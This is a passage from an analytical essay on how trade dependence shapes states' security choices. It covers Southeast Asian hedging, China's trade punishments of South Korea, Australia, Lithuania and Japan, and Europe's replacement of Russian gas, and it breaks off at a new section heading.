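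In *Reassessing Hedging*, Lim and Cooper think that writers use "hedging" too loosely. A government gives up nothing by trading with China and holding talks with the Pentagon if neither power objects. They would reserve the term for signals that leave the great powers unsure how far a state shares their security interests, because a state that sends such signals gives up some protection to keep its freedom. Far fewer states hedge by this definition, since U.S. treaty allies and states with major territorial disputes with China tend to balance against China.

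What we conclude about trade can depend on how we define hedging. Trade with China may have kept Vietnam from balancing if its policy counts as hedging, but has failed to do so if the policy counts as balancing. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) report that scholars still use "hedging" in conflicting ways, so it is safer to compare what governments have done.

### Cambodia, Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia

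Cambodia has been the closest of the four to Beijing. As chair of ASEAN in 2012, it blocked a joint statement on the South China Sea. In 2017 it cancelled military exercises with the United States, and China later paid to expand Cambodia's naval base at Ream. China's economic hold came from loans, investment and supplies. America and Europe bought most of Cambodia's clothing, so fear for its exports would have pushed it towards them instead. Cambodia also had reasons unrelated to trade. Goh notes that it values China as a counterweight to Thailand and Vietnam, its larger neighbours. Its rulers also needed a partner that would not object when they dissolved the main opposition party in 2017.

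Vietnam fought a border war with China in 1979 and disputes islands with it. When China placed an oil rig in waters Vietnam claims in 2014, Vietnam joined an American-led security initiative within weeks, while talks between the Vietnamese and Chinese communist parties calmed the dispute. Vietnam also bought six submarines from Russia, and in 2023 it raised relations with the United States to its highest diplomatic rank, which China already held. But Vietnam refuses to join alliances or host foreign bases, and when Goh wrote, it allowed American warships only one port visit a year. Trade may be one reason for these limits. Goh gives others: Vietnamese leaders' fear that Washington wants to subvert communist rule, and their view that a distant protector cannot replace tolerable relations with a permanent neighbour.

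The Philippines has changed its policy toward China and the United States twice since 2016. Benigno Aquino's government took China to an international tribunal and in 2014 gave American forces new access to Philippine bases. His successor, Rodrigo Duterte, set aside the tribunal's ruling in 2016, sought Chinese investment, and in 2020 gave notice that he would end the agreement under which American troops visit, though he withdrew the notice the next year. Ferdinand Marcos Jr., elected in 2022, raised the number of bases open to American forces from five to nine. China's share of Philippine trade rose gradually under both Duterte and Marcos, so it cannot explain why their policies differed so much. Duterte disliked the United States and wanted Chinese money for railways and bridges, much of which never came. Chinese ships continued to harass Filipino crews while he was in office, which helped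 make his policy unpopular.

Malaysia handles its disputes more quietly. Its officials publicly denied the American surveillance flights. When a Chinese coast guard ship stayed near reefs off Borneo in 2015, Malaysia protested and stepped up its patrols, and that September it held its first joint military exercise with China. It has also kept drilling for gas in waters that China claims. Fear for its exports could explain this behavior, but so could having a small navy close to China's larger one.

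### American tariffs and Chinese parts

In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs of 49 per cent on goods from Cambodia, 46 per cent on Vietnam, 24 per cent on Malaysia and 17 per cent on the Philippines. By August, after negotiations, all four countries faced 19 or 20 per cent, so the Philippines, a US treaty ally, did no better than Cambodia. Beijing warned governments not to make deals with Washington at China's expense. That October, Malaysia and Cambodia nevertheless signed agreements with Washington that commit them to support some US trade restrictions imposed for security reasons.

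Many of the region's factories use Chinese parts to make goods for American buyers, so losing either partner would stop the same production lines. This gives governments an economic reason to avoid choosing between the two. Their reliance on American buyers also gives the United States leverage over them. In July 2025 Trump told Cambodia and Thailand, which were fighting over their border, that he would make no trade deal with either until they stopped. They agreed to a ceasefire within days, though fighting resumed in December.

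The tariffs damaged confidence in the United States. The Straits Times' *China returns as S-E Asia’s preferred superpower* (2026) reports that the share of respondents who expected their country's relations with Washington to worsen rose from 14.2 to 29.5 per cent in a year. According to Databoks (2026), trust in the United States to champion free trade fell from 19 to 14.8 per cent, which ISEAS attributed to the tariffs. The Nation's *ASEAN survey finds China overtaking US as strategic partner* reports that Scot Marciel, a former American diplomat, was surprised that the tariffs had not done more to change which power respondents chose. The survey opened two days after the United States attacked Venezuela, so the tariffs may not account for the whole shift. It closed a week before American strikes on Iran, and the war has since raised fuel prices in the region. The Council on Foreign Relations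 (2026) thinks that the war has pushed Southeast Asia further towards China.

Military ties have not simply followed opinion. Cambodia, which had faced the highest American tariff in Southeast Asia, agreed in late 2025 to resume exercises with American forces, and the United States lifted its arms embargo on the country. More survey respondents in the region still worry about China's growing influence than welcome it, and their main concern in the South China Sea is Chinese intrusions into their countries' waters.

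### Why cooperation stays quiet

Trade may affect how a government balances even if it does not prevent balancing. The country in the earlier invented example, which would lose 5 if the dominant power stopped trading with it, can sign an open alliance with that power's rival or quietly let the rival's ships and aircraft use its bases. The alliance gives more security, but it costs more and is much more likely to provoke a halt in trade.

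| | Security gained | Direct cost | Chance of a halt in trade | Net gain | Net gain if there were no trade to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open alliance | 9 | 3 | 80% | 2 | 6 |
| Quiet access | 6 | 1 | 10% | 4.5 | 5 |

The country does better with quiet access when trade is at stake, and with an open alliance when it is not. If the threat grew until each arrangement gave twice as much security, the open alliance would again be the better choice, by 11 to 10.5. A dominant power can therefore use trade to keep its neighbours' cooperation with its rival small and deniable, but only as long as it does not frighten them too much.

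Malaysia's secrecy about defence cooperation fits this account, as does the Philippines' return to open alliance with the United States as pressure from Chinese ships increased. But Malaysia's neutrality predates the trade, and Vietnam's limits on defence ties stem partly from its history and form of government. Policy in the four countries also changed after clashes at sea, elections and threats to the rulers, while trade with China mostly kept growing. Geography and domestic politics therefore explain more than trade does about how far each government leans towards either power. Trade probably reinforces the habit of keeping defence cooperation quiet.

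The Philippines, which balances against China most openly, depended much less on the Chinese market in 2014 than Malaysia, Singapore or Vietnam did. This is what Hirschman would expect, and it supports a larger role for trade. But Indonesia depended on that market even less, and it has never sought an alliance with the United States.

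## Did China's trade punishments change the policies of Australia, Lithuania and South Korea?

Southeast Asian governments that keep their defence ties with Washington quiet may do so partly because they fear China would otherwise stop trading with them. Since 2016 China has restricted trade with South Korea, Australia and Lithuania, each time after the government did something Beijing resented. None of the three reversed its decision while the restrictions were at their worst. But South Korea accepted limits on its future defence policy, and in late 2026 Lithuania was trying to undo part of what it had done.

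### South Korea's missile battery

On 8 July 2016 South Korea and the United States announced that they would deploy THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, to counter the threat from North Korea. Beijing objected that the system's radar could see into China. China was South Korea's largest trading partner and took a quarter of its exports, according to Business Insider's *China is going after South Korea's wallet*.

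Beijing never announced sanctions against South Korea. In 2017, after the retail group Lotte handed over land for the missile defence battery, Chinese authorities closed 67 of its roughly 100 supermarkets in China for "safety" reasons, as Prospect's *South Korean missile defence has prompted a middle class boycott from Beijing* reported. Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea in March of that year, and sales of Korean cosmetics, food and cars in China fell.

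South Korea's tourism industry lost the most. Between March and October, Chinese visitor numbers were more than 60 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to Quartz's *China-South Korea relations in 2017* (2017). The budget office of South Korea's parliament put the loss at 7.5 trillion won (6.8 billion dollars), or about 0.4 per cent of national income, but said the true figure might be smaller because more tourists had come from other countries, according to Yicai Global's *China's Anti-THAAD Campaign Cost South Korea Almost USD7 Billion*.

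Moon Jae-in, who became president in May 2017, had criticised the hurried deployment, but he went ahead with it after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in September. On 30 October his government declared the "three noes": no more THAAD batteries, no part in an American regional missile defence system, and no three-way alliance with the United States and Japan. The next day China and South Korea agreed to restore normal relations. The Asan Forum's *Chinese Economic Coercion during the THAAD Dispute* treats this as the turning point, after which many Korean firms' difficulties gradually eased. Stangarone (2018) found that China had resumed group tours only from Beijing and Shandong, and that these tours could not visit Lotte's duty-free shops. Lotte sold its Chinese supermarkets that year.

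The battery stayed, so China did not get what it had asked for. Seoul gave up little with the three noes, since it had no firm plans to do any of the three things. But they concerned future balancing, which fits Ross's point that a power can deter a new policy more easily than it can reverse an old one. In 2022 the next South Korean government said that the three noes did not bind it, and in 2023 it agreed to closer security cooperation with the United States and Japan, but it still did not add a battery.

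### Australia's fourteen offences

In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origin of Covid-19. According to Oxford Analytica's *Australia demonstrates the limits of Chinese coercion*, Beijing took offence at the focus on the virus's origin and at talk of giving investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors. Relations were already poor because Australia had barred Huawei from its 5G network in 2018. In November 2020 Chinese diplomats gave journalists a list of 14 grievances, which included the Huawei ban and the inquiry. According to Asia Times, this was one of the rare occasions when China openly tied political complaints to economic pressure.

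China put anti-dumping tariffs on Australian barley and wine, suspended imports from four meat plants over alleged safety breaches and delayed coal shipments. It also restricted lobster, cotton, copper and timber. *The People’s Republic of China’s economic coercion in the Indo-Pacific* (Council on Geostrategy, 2025) estimates that the affected trade was worth about A$25 billion in 2019, or 1.3 per cent of Australia's national income.

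The University of Adelaide's *Significant losses in Australia-China trade call for resilience* (2023) estimates how much more Australia would have earned from selling nine restricted goods to China if it had kept its share of the Chinese market. It puts the gross loss at about A$3 billion in the first year, 2020, rising to some A$25 billion the next year and A$31 billion in 2022. Exporters made up much of this with sales elsewhere, which reduced the 2022 loss to very roughly A$11 billion, or about half a per cent of national income. Lost export revenue also overstates lost income, because a farmer who can't sell barley to China may plant something else. Modelling by Australia's Productivity Commission allowed for wider effects on the economy. According to the Lowy Institute's *It's no surprise Australia shrugged off China's campaign of trade coercion*, it confirmed that the damage was minimal.

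Trade losses that are small for a country can still be large for some of its regions. Australian wine exports to China had been worth about A$1.2 billion a year and almost disappeared. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Hidden Lessons from China’s Coercion Campaign against Australia* argues that the usual account misses these regional costs, as well as political concessions on issues other than those that started the dispute.

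Australia kept the Huawei ban and did not withdraw its call for an inquiry. In September 2021, while the restrictions were in force, it announced AUKUS, an agreement under which the United States and Britain will help it acquire nuclear-powered submarines. A government elected in May 2022 softened its tone toward Beijing but kept AUKUS. China then lifted the restrictions one by one, from coal in early 2023 to lobster at the end of 2024. Australia suspended its complaints at the World Trade Organization (WTO) over barley and wine while China reviewed the tariffs, but this concession did not affect its alliances or armaments.

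### Lithuania and the name of an office

In November 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open a "Taiwanese Representative Office" in Vilnius. Taiwan's offices elsewhere in the European Union use the name "Taipei", which avoids suggesting that Taiwan is a state. China downgraded diplomatic relations and removed Lithuania from its customs system. *China sanctions vs Taiwan investments* (Deveikis, 2022) reported that Chinese customs cleared 3 million euros of Lithuanian goods that December, compared with 35 million a year earlier.

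Lithuania had little trade with China to lose. Only 0.7 per cent of its exports went there directly in the first nine months of 2021, or 3.2 per cent counting goods that passed through other countries. Asia Society Policy Institute's *Resilience and Resolve* (2024) suggests this lack of leverage may have led Beijing to try a new tactic, pressing multinational companies to drop their Lithuanian suppliers. German firms with plants in Lithuania could no longer get Chinese parts. Their chamber of commerce warned the Lithuanian government that German investors might have to close those plants unless Lithuania repaired relations with China, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-Lithuania tension*. CSIS's *China's Economic Coercion* adds that the pressure raised costs for Lithuanian firms that had planned to avoid the restrictions by shifting production to subsidiaries in other countries.

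Lithuania's central bank forecast that a complete halt in direct exports to China would reduce national output by 0.1 percentage points in 2022 and 0.2 in 2023. Lost investment could raise the damage to as much as 0.5 and 1.3 points. Hyndle-Hussein (2026), in *Lithuania*, judges that the actual damage was less severe than forecast. Exports to China fell by 80 per cent in the first ten months of 2022 and recovered to 208 million euros in 2024, still well below the 2020 peak of about 300 million. Food producers had not regained access to the Chinese market.

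The EU complained to the WTO in January 2022. LRT (2025) reported that the European Commission's lawyers struggled to prove the restrictions existed because China had never announced them, and that the case was in its second suspension by early 2025. The EU dropped the case that December, saying the relevant trade had resumed. According to Via Baltica's *Lithuania*, Lithuania's foreign ministry did not object but pointed out that China still restricted five categories of exports and two Lithuanian banks.

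By then Lithuania had a new government, led by the Social Democrats, which wanted normal relations with Beijing. In February 2026 President Gitanas Nausėda still said that only Taiwan could rename the office. On 24 September the foreign ministry asked Taiwan to do so within a week, and offered an investment agreement and talks on double taxation in return (Daily Baltic, *Lithuanian ministry urges Taiwan to rename Vilnius office*, 2026). In late November Nausėda said that the government could act without Taiwan's agreement, and the prime minister said he was considering revoking the office's legal status. The president's adviser then called the name "a very small matter" and said that Lithuania did not want to close the office (Daily Baltic, *Lithuania says Taiwan office can stay under a new name*, 2026). By 2 December Taiwan had not agreed to the change.

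The trade restrictions are a doubtful explanation for this change, because most of the trade had returned before Vilnius asked for a new name. Diplomatic relations had not recovered, and Nausėda described them as "practically zero". Taiwan had also invested less than Lithuania hoped. In 2022 it announced a 200 million dollar investment fund and a billion dollars in credit for the region, but its direct investment in Lithuania was only 7.2 million euros in 2024. As discussed earlier, a coalition can make defiance less harmful by replacing what the dominant power withholds, but Lithuania's leaders think Taiwan did this poorly.

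Lithuania's case also goes against Hirschman's later view that a small country benefits because it pays closer attention to the relationship than the large one does. Keeping relations frozen did China almost no harm, so it could wait five years for Lithuanian politics to change.

### Why the losses were smaller than the trade shares implied

The table compares each country's sales to China with what it lost or might have lost. The loss figures measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

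| Country | Exports going to China before the dispute | Loss as a share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 25% | About 0.4% (tourism, 2017) |
| Australia | About 40% (goods only) | About 0.5% (net export revenue, 2022) |
| Lithuania | 0.7% directly | 0.2% from direct exports, up to 1.3% with lost investment (forecast for 2023) |

Of the three countries, Australia sent the largest share of its exports to China and Lithuania by far the smallest, yet the worst forecast was for Lithuania. By Hirschman's arithmetic, a country that sends 40 per cent of its exports to one buyer must raise its other sales by 67 per cent to replace that buyer. Australia never had to replace China, because Beijing restricted goods that made up only 5 to 10 per cent of Australian exports. China did not restrict iron ore. Its steel mills got about 60 per cent of their imported ore from Australia, and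 no other country could have supplied that much. Similarly, South Korea's exports to China rose in 2017, largely because Chinese factories needed its memory chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s Limited Retaliation Options Against THAAD Deployment in South Korea* had argued in 2016 that China could not punish South Korea without harming itself.

Exporters often found other buyers for the restricted goods. Suppose China replaces 100 tonnes of Australian coal with Indonesian coal that would have gone to India. India is then 100 tonnes short and can buy from Australia. If the Australian mines sell India 90 tonnes at a price 10 per cent lower, they lose 19 per cent of their income from the original 100 tonnes, rather than all of it, as the Chinese embargo seemed to threaten. The University of Adelaide's *Australia must improve trade strategy in face of China coercion* (2021) reports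 that exporters found new customers for barley, copper ore and some coal, but sold wine and lobster with difficulty and for less. Exporters were also lucky that world commodity prices were high in 2021 and 2022.

Bulgaria in 1938 could not have diverted its trade so easily, since most of its possible customers had import quotas or exchange controls. Diversion protects a country only if other markets are open and the dominant power is one buyer among many.

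### Did the public turn against China?

In South Korea, the Pew Research Center found that the share of people with a favourable view of China fell from 61 per cent in 2015 to 34 per cent in the spring of 2017, and was still 34 per cent in 2019, two years after the settlement. In Australia, the share of people in the Lowy Institute's annual poll who saw China as more of a security threat than an economic partner rose from 41 per cent in early 2020 to 63 per cent a year later, the period in which China imposed most of its restrictions.

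Trade was not the only reason. The share of Australians who trusted China to act responsibly fell from 52 per cent in 2018 to 23 per cent in early 2020, before the restrictions began. The pandemic and the crackdown in Hong Kong also damaged China's reputation in both countries.

In Lithuania, by contrast, 63.3 per cent of respondents to a February 2024 survey cited by Hyndle-Hussein thought the country should not interfere in China's internal affairs, and 47.6 per cent thought it should avoid criticising China because the Chinese market mattered more than Taiwan's. Many Lithuanians saw the dispute as their government's mistake. Nausėda has complained that the previous foreign minister approved the office without consulting other institutions. South Koreans and Australians had more reason to see the restrictions as an attack on their security or their right to speak.

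Governments' choices of allies are stronger evidence than polls. Australia and Lithuania both moved closer to the United States during their disputes with China. But both had other reasons to do so, since Australia feared China's growing navy and Lithuania feared Russia. We can be more confident that the trade restrictions failed to prevent these moves than that they caused them.

### Punishing one government and warning others

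Beijing may have cared less about changing Australian policy than about what other governments learned from the dispute. If so, the punishment could have succeeded by deterring them, even if Australia did not change course. Researchers can rarely observe this effect, because they would have to identify steps that governments avoided for fear of punishment, such as allowing a Taiwanese office to open or proposing an inquiry.

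Lithuania's case provides a little evidence that China's punishments deter other governments. No other EU government has let Taiwan open an office under the name "Taiwanese", and when Estonia agreed in 2023 to admit an office, it specified the name "Taipei". However, "Taipei" was already the usual name, so other governments may not have wanted to change it anyway.

A punishment also changes other governments' estimates of how likely China is to punish them and how much it would hurt, and these changes can offset each other. Suppose a government believed there was a 30 per cent chance that China would stop trading with it, causing a loss of 5. Its expected loss would be 1.5. After watching Australia, whose exporters found other buyers, it might raise the chance to 80 per cent but lower the loss to 2. Its expected loss would then be 1.6, barely more than before. A punishment therefore has to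 hurt its target visibly to deter others.

### Rare earths and the dispute with Japan

In later disputes China restricted exports that are harder to replace than customers for coal. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, engines and electronics. On 4 April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. President Trump retreated in the trade war after American companies lost their supplies, according to a press report summarised in OODA Loop's *China Deprives Japan of Rare-Earths Supply, Escalating Dispute*.

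China also punished Japan after its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament on 7 November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could prompt a Japanese military response if it threatened Japan's survival. China demanded a retraction, advised its citizens not to visit Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood. On 6 January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japanese military users or for any purpose that would strengthen Japan's military. China's commerce ministry said that civilian users would not be affected, Asia Times reported. But by mid-2026 car makers were short of material for magnets, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026).

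The clearest figures are for yttrium oxide, which manufacturers use in chip-making equipment and heat-resistant coatings. China sent Japan 18 tonnes from January to September 2026, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier, according to Chinese customs data reported in World Journal's *日相涉台爭議發言滿1年 中管制稀土 「釔」銷日劇減98%*. China's total exports of yttrium oxide fell by only 26 per cent, so it was singling out Japan. In October there were reports that Japan's stocks might run out within months.

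At early 2025 prices, 887 tonnes of yttrium oxide cost less than 10 million dollars. But Nomura Research Institute estimated that a year of restrictions on all rare earths could cost Japan about 17 billion dollars, according to investingLive's *China curbs rare earth exports to Japan* (2026). That is about 0.4 per cent of Japan's national income, roughly what South Korea lost in tourism. China would give up very little revenue to inflict this loss. Japan's loss would also grow as its stocks ran out, whereas Australian exporters' losses shrank as they found new buyers.

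The lesson from wine and coal therefore no longer holds for costs, but so far it has held for policy. Takaichi said in January that her remarks did not mean Japan would automatically fight over Taiwan, but she had not retracted them a year after making them, according to the timeline in Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM’s Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China*. Her refusal was popular. Takshashila Institution's *Why China’s economic coercion did not work with Japan* (2026) credits the dispute with giving her some of the highest approval ratings of any recent Japanese prime minister, and she won a large majority in the election she called that winter. Japanese businesses have been trying to ease the tension, but they haven't changed the government's position on Taiwan. A year is a short time to judge by, since Lithuania took almost five years to ask for the Taiwanese office to be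 renamed.

Export controls can also weaken balancing without changing the target's policy. The January ban and a later one on 20 Japanese organisations, including units of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, restrict materials that Japan needs for weapons. In the earlier inequality, lost trade (*T*) was separate from the cost of arming (*A*), but these bans raise *A* directly. They turn Hirschman's supply effect against a rival and could slow Japan's rearmament.

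China has also treated the United States and its ally Japan differently. Under a truce extended in September 2026, it suspended rare-earth controls affecting American buyers until 10 January 2027 but kept those aimed at Japan. Bloomberg Government's *Xi Is Testing Japan’s Ties With Trump in Latest Trade Battle* (2026) had described the January ban as a test of Trump's support for Japan. Washington has its own reason to help, because American factories depend on Japanese components, and has asked China to sell more to Japan as well.

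## How can a dependent state get out, and what does it cost?

Since 2010, Japan has tried to depend less on Chinese rare earths, but it is still short of yttrium. The European Union (EU) replaced most of its Russian gas within two years of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but it had little choice about the pace because Russia stopped much of the supply. We can compare the damage with forecasts that economists and industry leaders had published months earlier.

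### How Europe lost its main gas supplier

The EU imports nearly nine tenths of its gas, and in 2021 almost half of those imports came from Russia. The table combines European Commission figures from Enerdata's *Volume of Russian gas imported by the EU fell by 46%*, S&P Global and the Council of the EU's *Where does the EU's gas come from?*

| Year | Russian gas imported (billion cubic metres) | Share of EU gas imports (%) |
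|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Over 150 | 45 |
| 2022 | 78.8 | 24 |
| 2023 | 42.9 | 15 |
| 2024 | 52 | 19 |
| 2025 | 36 | 12.5 |

*Russian gas import contracts and diversification* (2026), a report by ACER, the EU's agency of energy regulators, puts Russian gas at about 12 per cent of EU gas demand in 2026. Kommersant's *ЕК* (2026) gives almost 10 per cent for November.

Russia had already interrupted gas supplies in January 2009. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/261* (2026), which now bans Russian gas, that cut affected 18 member states, some of which received no gas for nearly two weeks. In 2021 Gazprom, the state-controlled Russian exporter, sold less gas on European exchanges and left its European storage sites unusually empty. After invading Ukraine, Russia demanded payment in roubles, and in April 2022 it cut off Poland and Bulgaria when they refused. Finland and the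 main Dutch and Danish buyers lost their deliveries next. Gazprom reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, its pipeline under the Baltic Sea to Germany, to 40 per cent of capacity in June and 20 per cent in July, and stopped it at the start of September. Explosions wrecked most of the Nord Stream pipes later that month.

European gas had usually cost around 20 euros per megawatt-hour, but in August 2022 the price briefly passed 300. EU governments set aside more than 500 billion euros to shield households and firms, according to the think tank Bruegel. Germany approved a fund of up to 200 billion, though it spent far less because prices fell.

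By Hirschman's arithmetic, a buyer that loses a supplier with a 45 per cent share must buy 82 per cent more from its other suppliers to replace it. By 2025 the EU was buying only about 40 per cent more gas from suppliers other than Russia, because it used less and still bought some Russian gas. Between 2021 and 2025, American deliveries rose from 18.9 to 75.6 billion cubic metres and Norwegian deliveries from 79.5 to 89.3 billion. The Commission reports that EU demand fell by 17 per cent between August 2022 and January 2025, which saved about 70 billion cubic metres a year.

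Most of the new supply was liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid for shipping. Germany had no terminal to receive it. The government chartered floating terminals, shortened its planning procedures and opened the first terminal at Wilhelmshaven in December 2022, about ten months after deciding to build. Europe also outbid poorer countries for cargoes. Pakistan repeatedly failed to find sellers in the summer of 2022 and had long power cuts, a harm that European budgets don't include.

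### Why the forecasts of collapse were wrong

In March 2022, Rüdiger Bachmann and eight other economists, including Moll and Schularick, estimated that losing Russian energy would reduce German output by 0.5 to 3 per cent. Another economist, Tom Krebs, thought the loss might reach 12 per cent. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called calculations like Bachmann's "irresponsible", according to climateerinvest's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023). *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) quotes the question "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?", which Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, asked on 31 March 2022.

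They disagreed mainly about how easily an economy can do without gas. In a standard model, output after a shortage, as a fraction of what it was before, is

*Y* = [*α* · *g*^((σ − 1)/σ) + 1 − *α*]^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where *α* is the share of gas in total costs, *g* is the fraction of the gas that remains, and σ measures how readily users replace gas with other things. If σ is zero, each product needs a fixed amount of gas. The table shows what happens when gas makes up 1 per cent of costs and 30 per cent of it disappears, roughly the shortfall that Bachmann's group assumed.

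| σ | Loss of output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.05 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.8% |

A small change in σ therefore turns a mild recession into a catastrophe. Brudermüller knew his own plants, where σ is close to zero because they need natural gas to make ammonia. But Germany can import ammonia. As Moll et al. put it, elasticities are larger for the whole economy than for a single firm, and Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023) quotes this as the theory that the outcome confirmed.

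German gas use fell by about a fifth, more in industry than in homes, and output dipped by well under 1 per cent that winter, partly because of policy. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution by Moll, Schularick, and Zachmann*, pointed out that forecasts like Bachmann's assume that governments leave price signals in place, which many have not done. Germany's gas subsidy preserved the signal by limiting the price to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour for only 80 per cent of a household's previous use. If the market price was 20 cents, a household that had used 20,000 kilowatt-hours received 8 cents on 16,000 of them, or 1,280 euros, however much gas it now burned. It therefore still saved the full 20 cents on each kilowatt-hour it did without, compared with 12 cents if the government had capped the price of all its gas.

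Warm weather also helped, and because the gas stopped in September rather than April, Germany had the summer to fill its storage. Moll and his colleagues nonetheless concluded that Germany could have withstood an import stop from April 2022, according to ECONtribute's *How Germany Made It Through Winter Without Russian Gas* (2023).

Output figures leave out part of the cost, because a country that pays foreigners more for its fuel becomes poorer even if its factories produce just as much. In autumn 2022 the ifo Institute estimated this loss at about 110 billion euros over three years, or 3 per cent of a year's output. Energy-intensive industry also shrank by more than a tenth, and BASF closed part of its main site at Ludwigshafen. Hassan thought the shock may have been major for BASF but not for the whole economy. An industry that lobbies against a break with a supplier may therefore be right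 about its own losses but greatly overstate the country's.

### Did gas restrain Europe before 2022?

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, dependence on Russian gas restrained European governments mostly on gas itself. That July the EU restricted Russian banks' borrowing, the arms trade with Russia and exports of oil-drilling equipment, but left the gas industry alone. Germany's association for trade with eastern Europe had warned that 300,000 German jobs depended on business with Russia, and the head of Siemens had visited Vladimir Putin within weeks of the annexation. Chancellor Angela Merkel backed the sanctions anyway after a Russian missile brought down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine. Member states renewed them unanimously every six months, although many of them bought Russian gas.

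Meanwhile, Germany became more dependent. In 2015 BASF handed Gazprom control of Germany's largest gas storage site in an asset swap. The same year Gazprom and five western European companies agreed to build Nord Stream 2, which would double the capacity of the Baltic route. Poland, Ukraine and the United States objected that the pipeline would let Russia cut off gas through Ukraine while still supplying Germany. Merkel's government long described it as a commercial project and did not stop it even after Russian agents poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Gazprom finished the pipeline in September 2021.

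Lobbying, conviction and capture all played a part. Companies wanted cheap gas, and many politicians in both main parties believed that the gas trade West Germany began with the Soviet Union in the 1970s had helped end the Cold War. Gerhard Schröder became chairman of Nord Stream's shareholders' committee within months of leaving the chancellery in 2005. In 2021 the state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, where the pipeline comes ashore, set up a foundation that took 20 million euros from the Nord Stream 2 company and helped complete it despite American sanctions.

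Other countries' policies don't fit the claim that gas was decisive. Lithuania bought all its gas from Gazprom in 2014 and was one of the strongest supporters of sanctions. France bought a much smaller share of its gas from Russia than Germany did, yet President Emmanuel Macron sought a new relationship with Putin in 2019. Germany refused to send weapons to Ukraine until the invasion, but it had a long-standing rule against arming countries at war. So gas probably explains why Germany built a pipeline its allies opposed, and why sanctions spared Gazprom's exports. It explains much less about whether governments resisted Russia. Putin may still have expected more restraint from his customers than he got, which would have made the invasion look less damaging to Russia.

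### Sanctions and weapons after the invasion

Scholz suspended the approval of Nord Stream 2 on 22 February 2022, two days before the full-scale invasion. On 26 February his government agreed to send Ukraine anti-tank weapons and anti-aircraft missiles. Russia had supplied 55 per cent of the gas Germany used in 2021, and the gas was still flowing, so dependence did not prevent this decision even when it was near its peak. In the inequality *B* > *A* + *pT*, the possible loss of trade (*T*) had not changed, but the value of resisting (*B*) had risen far above it.

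Dependence shaped the sanctions. The EU disconnected several Russian banks from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions, but spared Gazprombank, which handled payments for gas. It sanctioned seaborne Russian oil in 2022 but did not sanction gas imports until October 2025, when it adopted a package that bans Russian LNG from 2027. Volksstimme's *Milliarden für Moskau* attributes the delay to dependence. Sanctions on gas also needed the consent of all 27 members, as Cyprus Mail's *EU countries give final approval to Russian gas ban* (2026) notes. Moll and colleagues argue that the failure to act sooner "represents a major missed opportunity" to stand up to Putin. According to a German member of the European Parliament cited in UNIAN's *ЄС остаточно відмовиться від російського газу*, EU countries have given Ukraine 231.5 billion euros since 2022, while 232 billion has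 gone from the EU to Russia, partly for gas.

Russia lost most of its gas leverage over Germany when it stopped deliveries through Nord Stream, because Germany then had little Russian gas left to lose. Scholz still hesitated to send battle tanks to Ukraine until January 2023, but gas can't have been the reason, since the deliveries had ended more than four months earlier. He feared escalation and wanted the United States to send tanks too.

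### The countries that kept buying

Hungary and Slovakia voted against the EU ban on Russian gas in January 2026, and Bulgaria abstained. Both opponents are landlocked, bought most of their gas from Russia before the war, and had governments that wanted good relations with Moscow. But policy in both countries has changed with elections while the pipelines stayed the same. Slovakia gave Ukraine an air-defence system in 2022 and fighter jets in 2023, when it was as dependent on Russian gas as ever. Later in 2023, Robert Fico won an election on a promise to end military aid.

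Hungary changed in the other direction. Its new government has lifted the veto on Ukraine's EU accession talks, although Hungary still buys Russian gas under a contract that runs to 2036. By the test set out at the start, the rulers' own interests explain these shifts better than trade does. In December 2026 the economy minister, István Kapitány, said that Hungary wanted to be ready to stop buying Russian gas by November 2027. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Hungary plans to end Russian gas imports by November 2027* (2026), he said that changing supplier would add transport costs but would not affect the purchase price, because contracts follow the Dutch benchmark. If he is right, Hungary could have switched more easily than its previous government admitted.

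The EU's gas ban, which applies in stages, took the form of an ordinary law, so a large majority could pass it over Hungary's objections. Sanctions lapse unless all members renew them every six months, as Volksstimme explains. The gas law needs no such renewal, and the EU's energy commissioner expects it to survive a peace settlement that ends the sanctions.

| Type of purchase | Ban starts |
|---|---|
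| Contracts signed on or after 17 June 2025 | 18 March 2026 |
| Older contracts of up to a year, LNG | 25 April 2026 |
| Older contracts of up to a year, pipeline gas | 17 June 2026 |
| Older contracts of more than a year, LNG | 1 January 2027 |
| Older contracts of more than a year, pipeline gas | 30 September 2027 |

If the Commission finds that a country may miss its 2027 storage target, that country's last date moves to 1 November 2027. Landlocked countries that lost their original delivery route may use short-term purchases to fulfil a long-term contract until the same 2027 deadline. This helps Slovakia, because Ukraine stopped the transit of Russian gas at the end of 2024, as BISI's *EU-Russian Gas Phase-Out* notes. In a declared emergency, the Commission can also suspend the ban for up to four weeks at a time.

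Western European companies have bought heavily from Russia before the deadline. The EU paid about 10.2 billion euros for gas from Russia's Yamal LNG plant in the first eleven months of 2026, nearly 3 billion more than in all of 2025, according to UNN's *The EU spent more than €10 billion on Russian gas* (2026). France bought the most, followed by Belgium, and both governments support Ukraine. Belgium passes much of this gas on to Germany and the Netherlands, according to the Brussels Times' *Belgium under pressure as EU gives final green light*. A country's purchases from Russia are therefore a poor guide to its political alignment.

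### American gas instead of Russian

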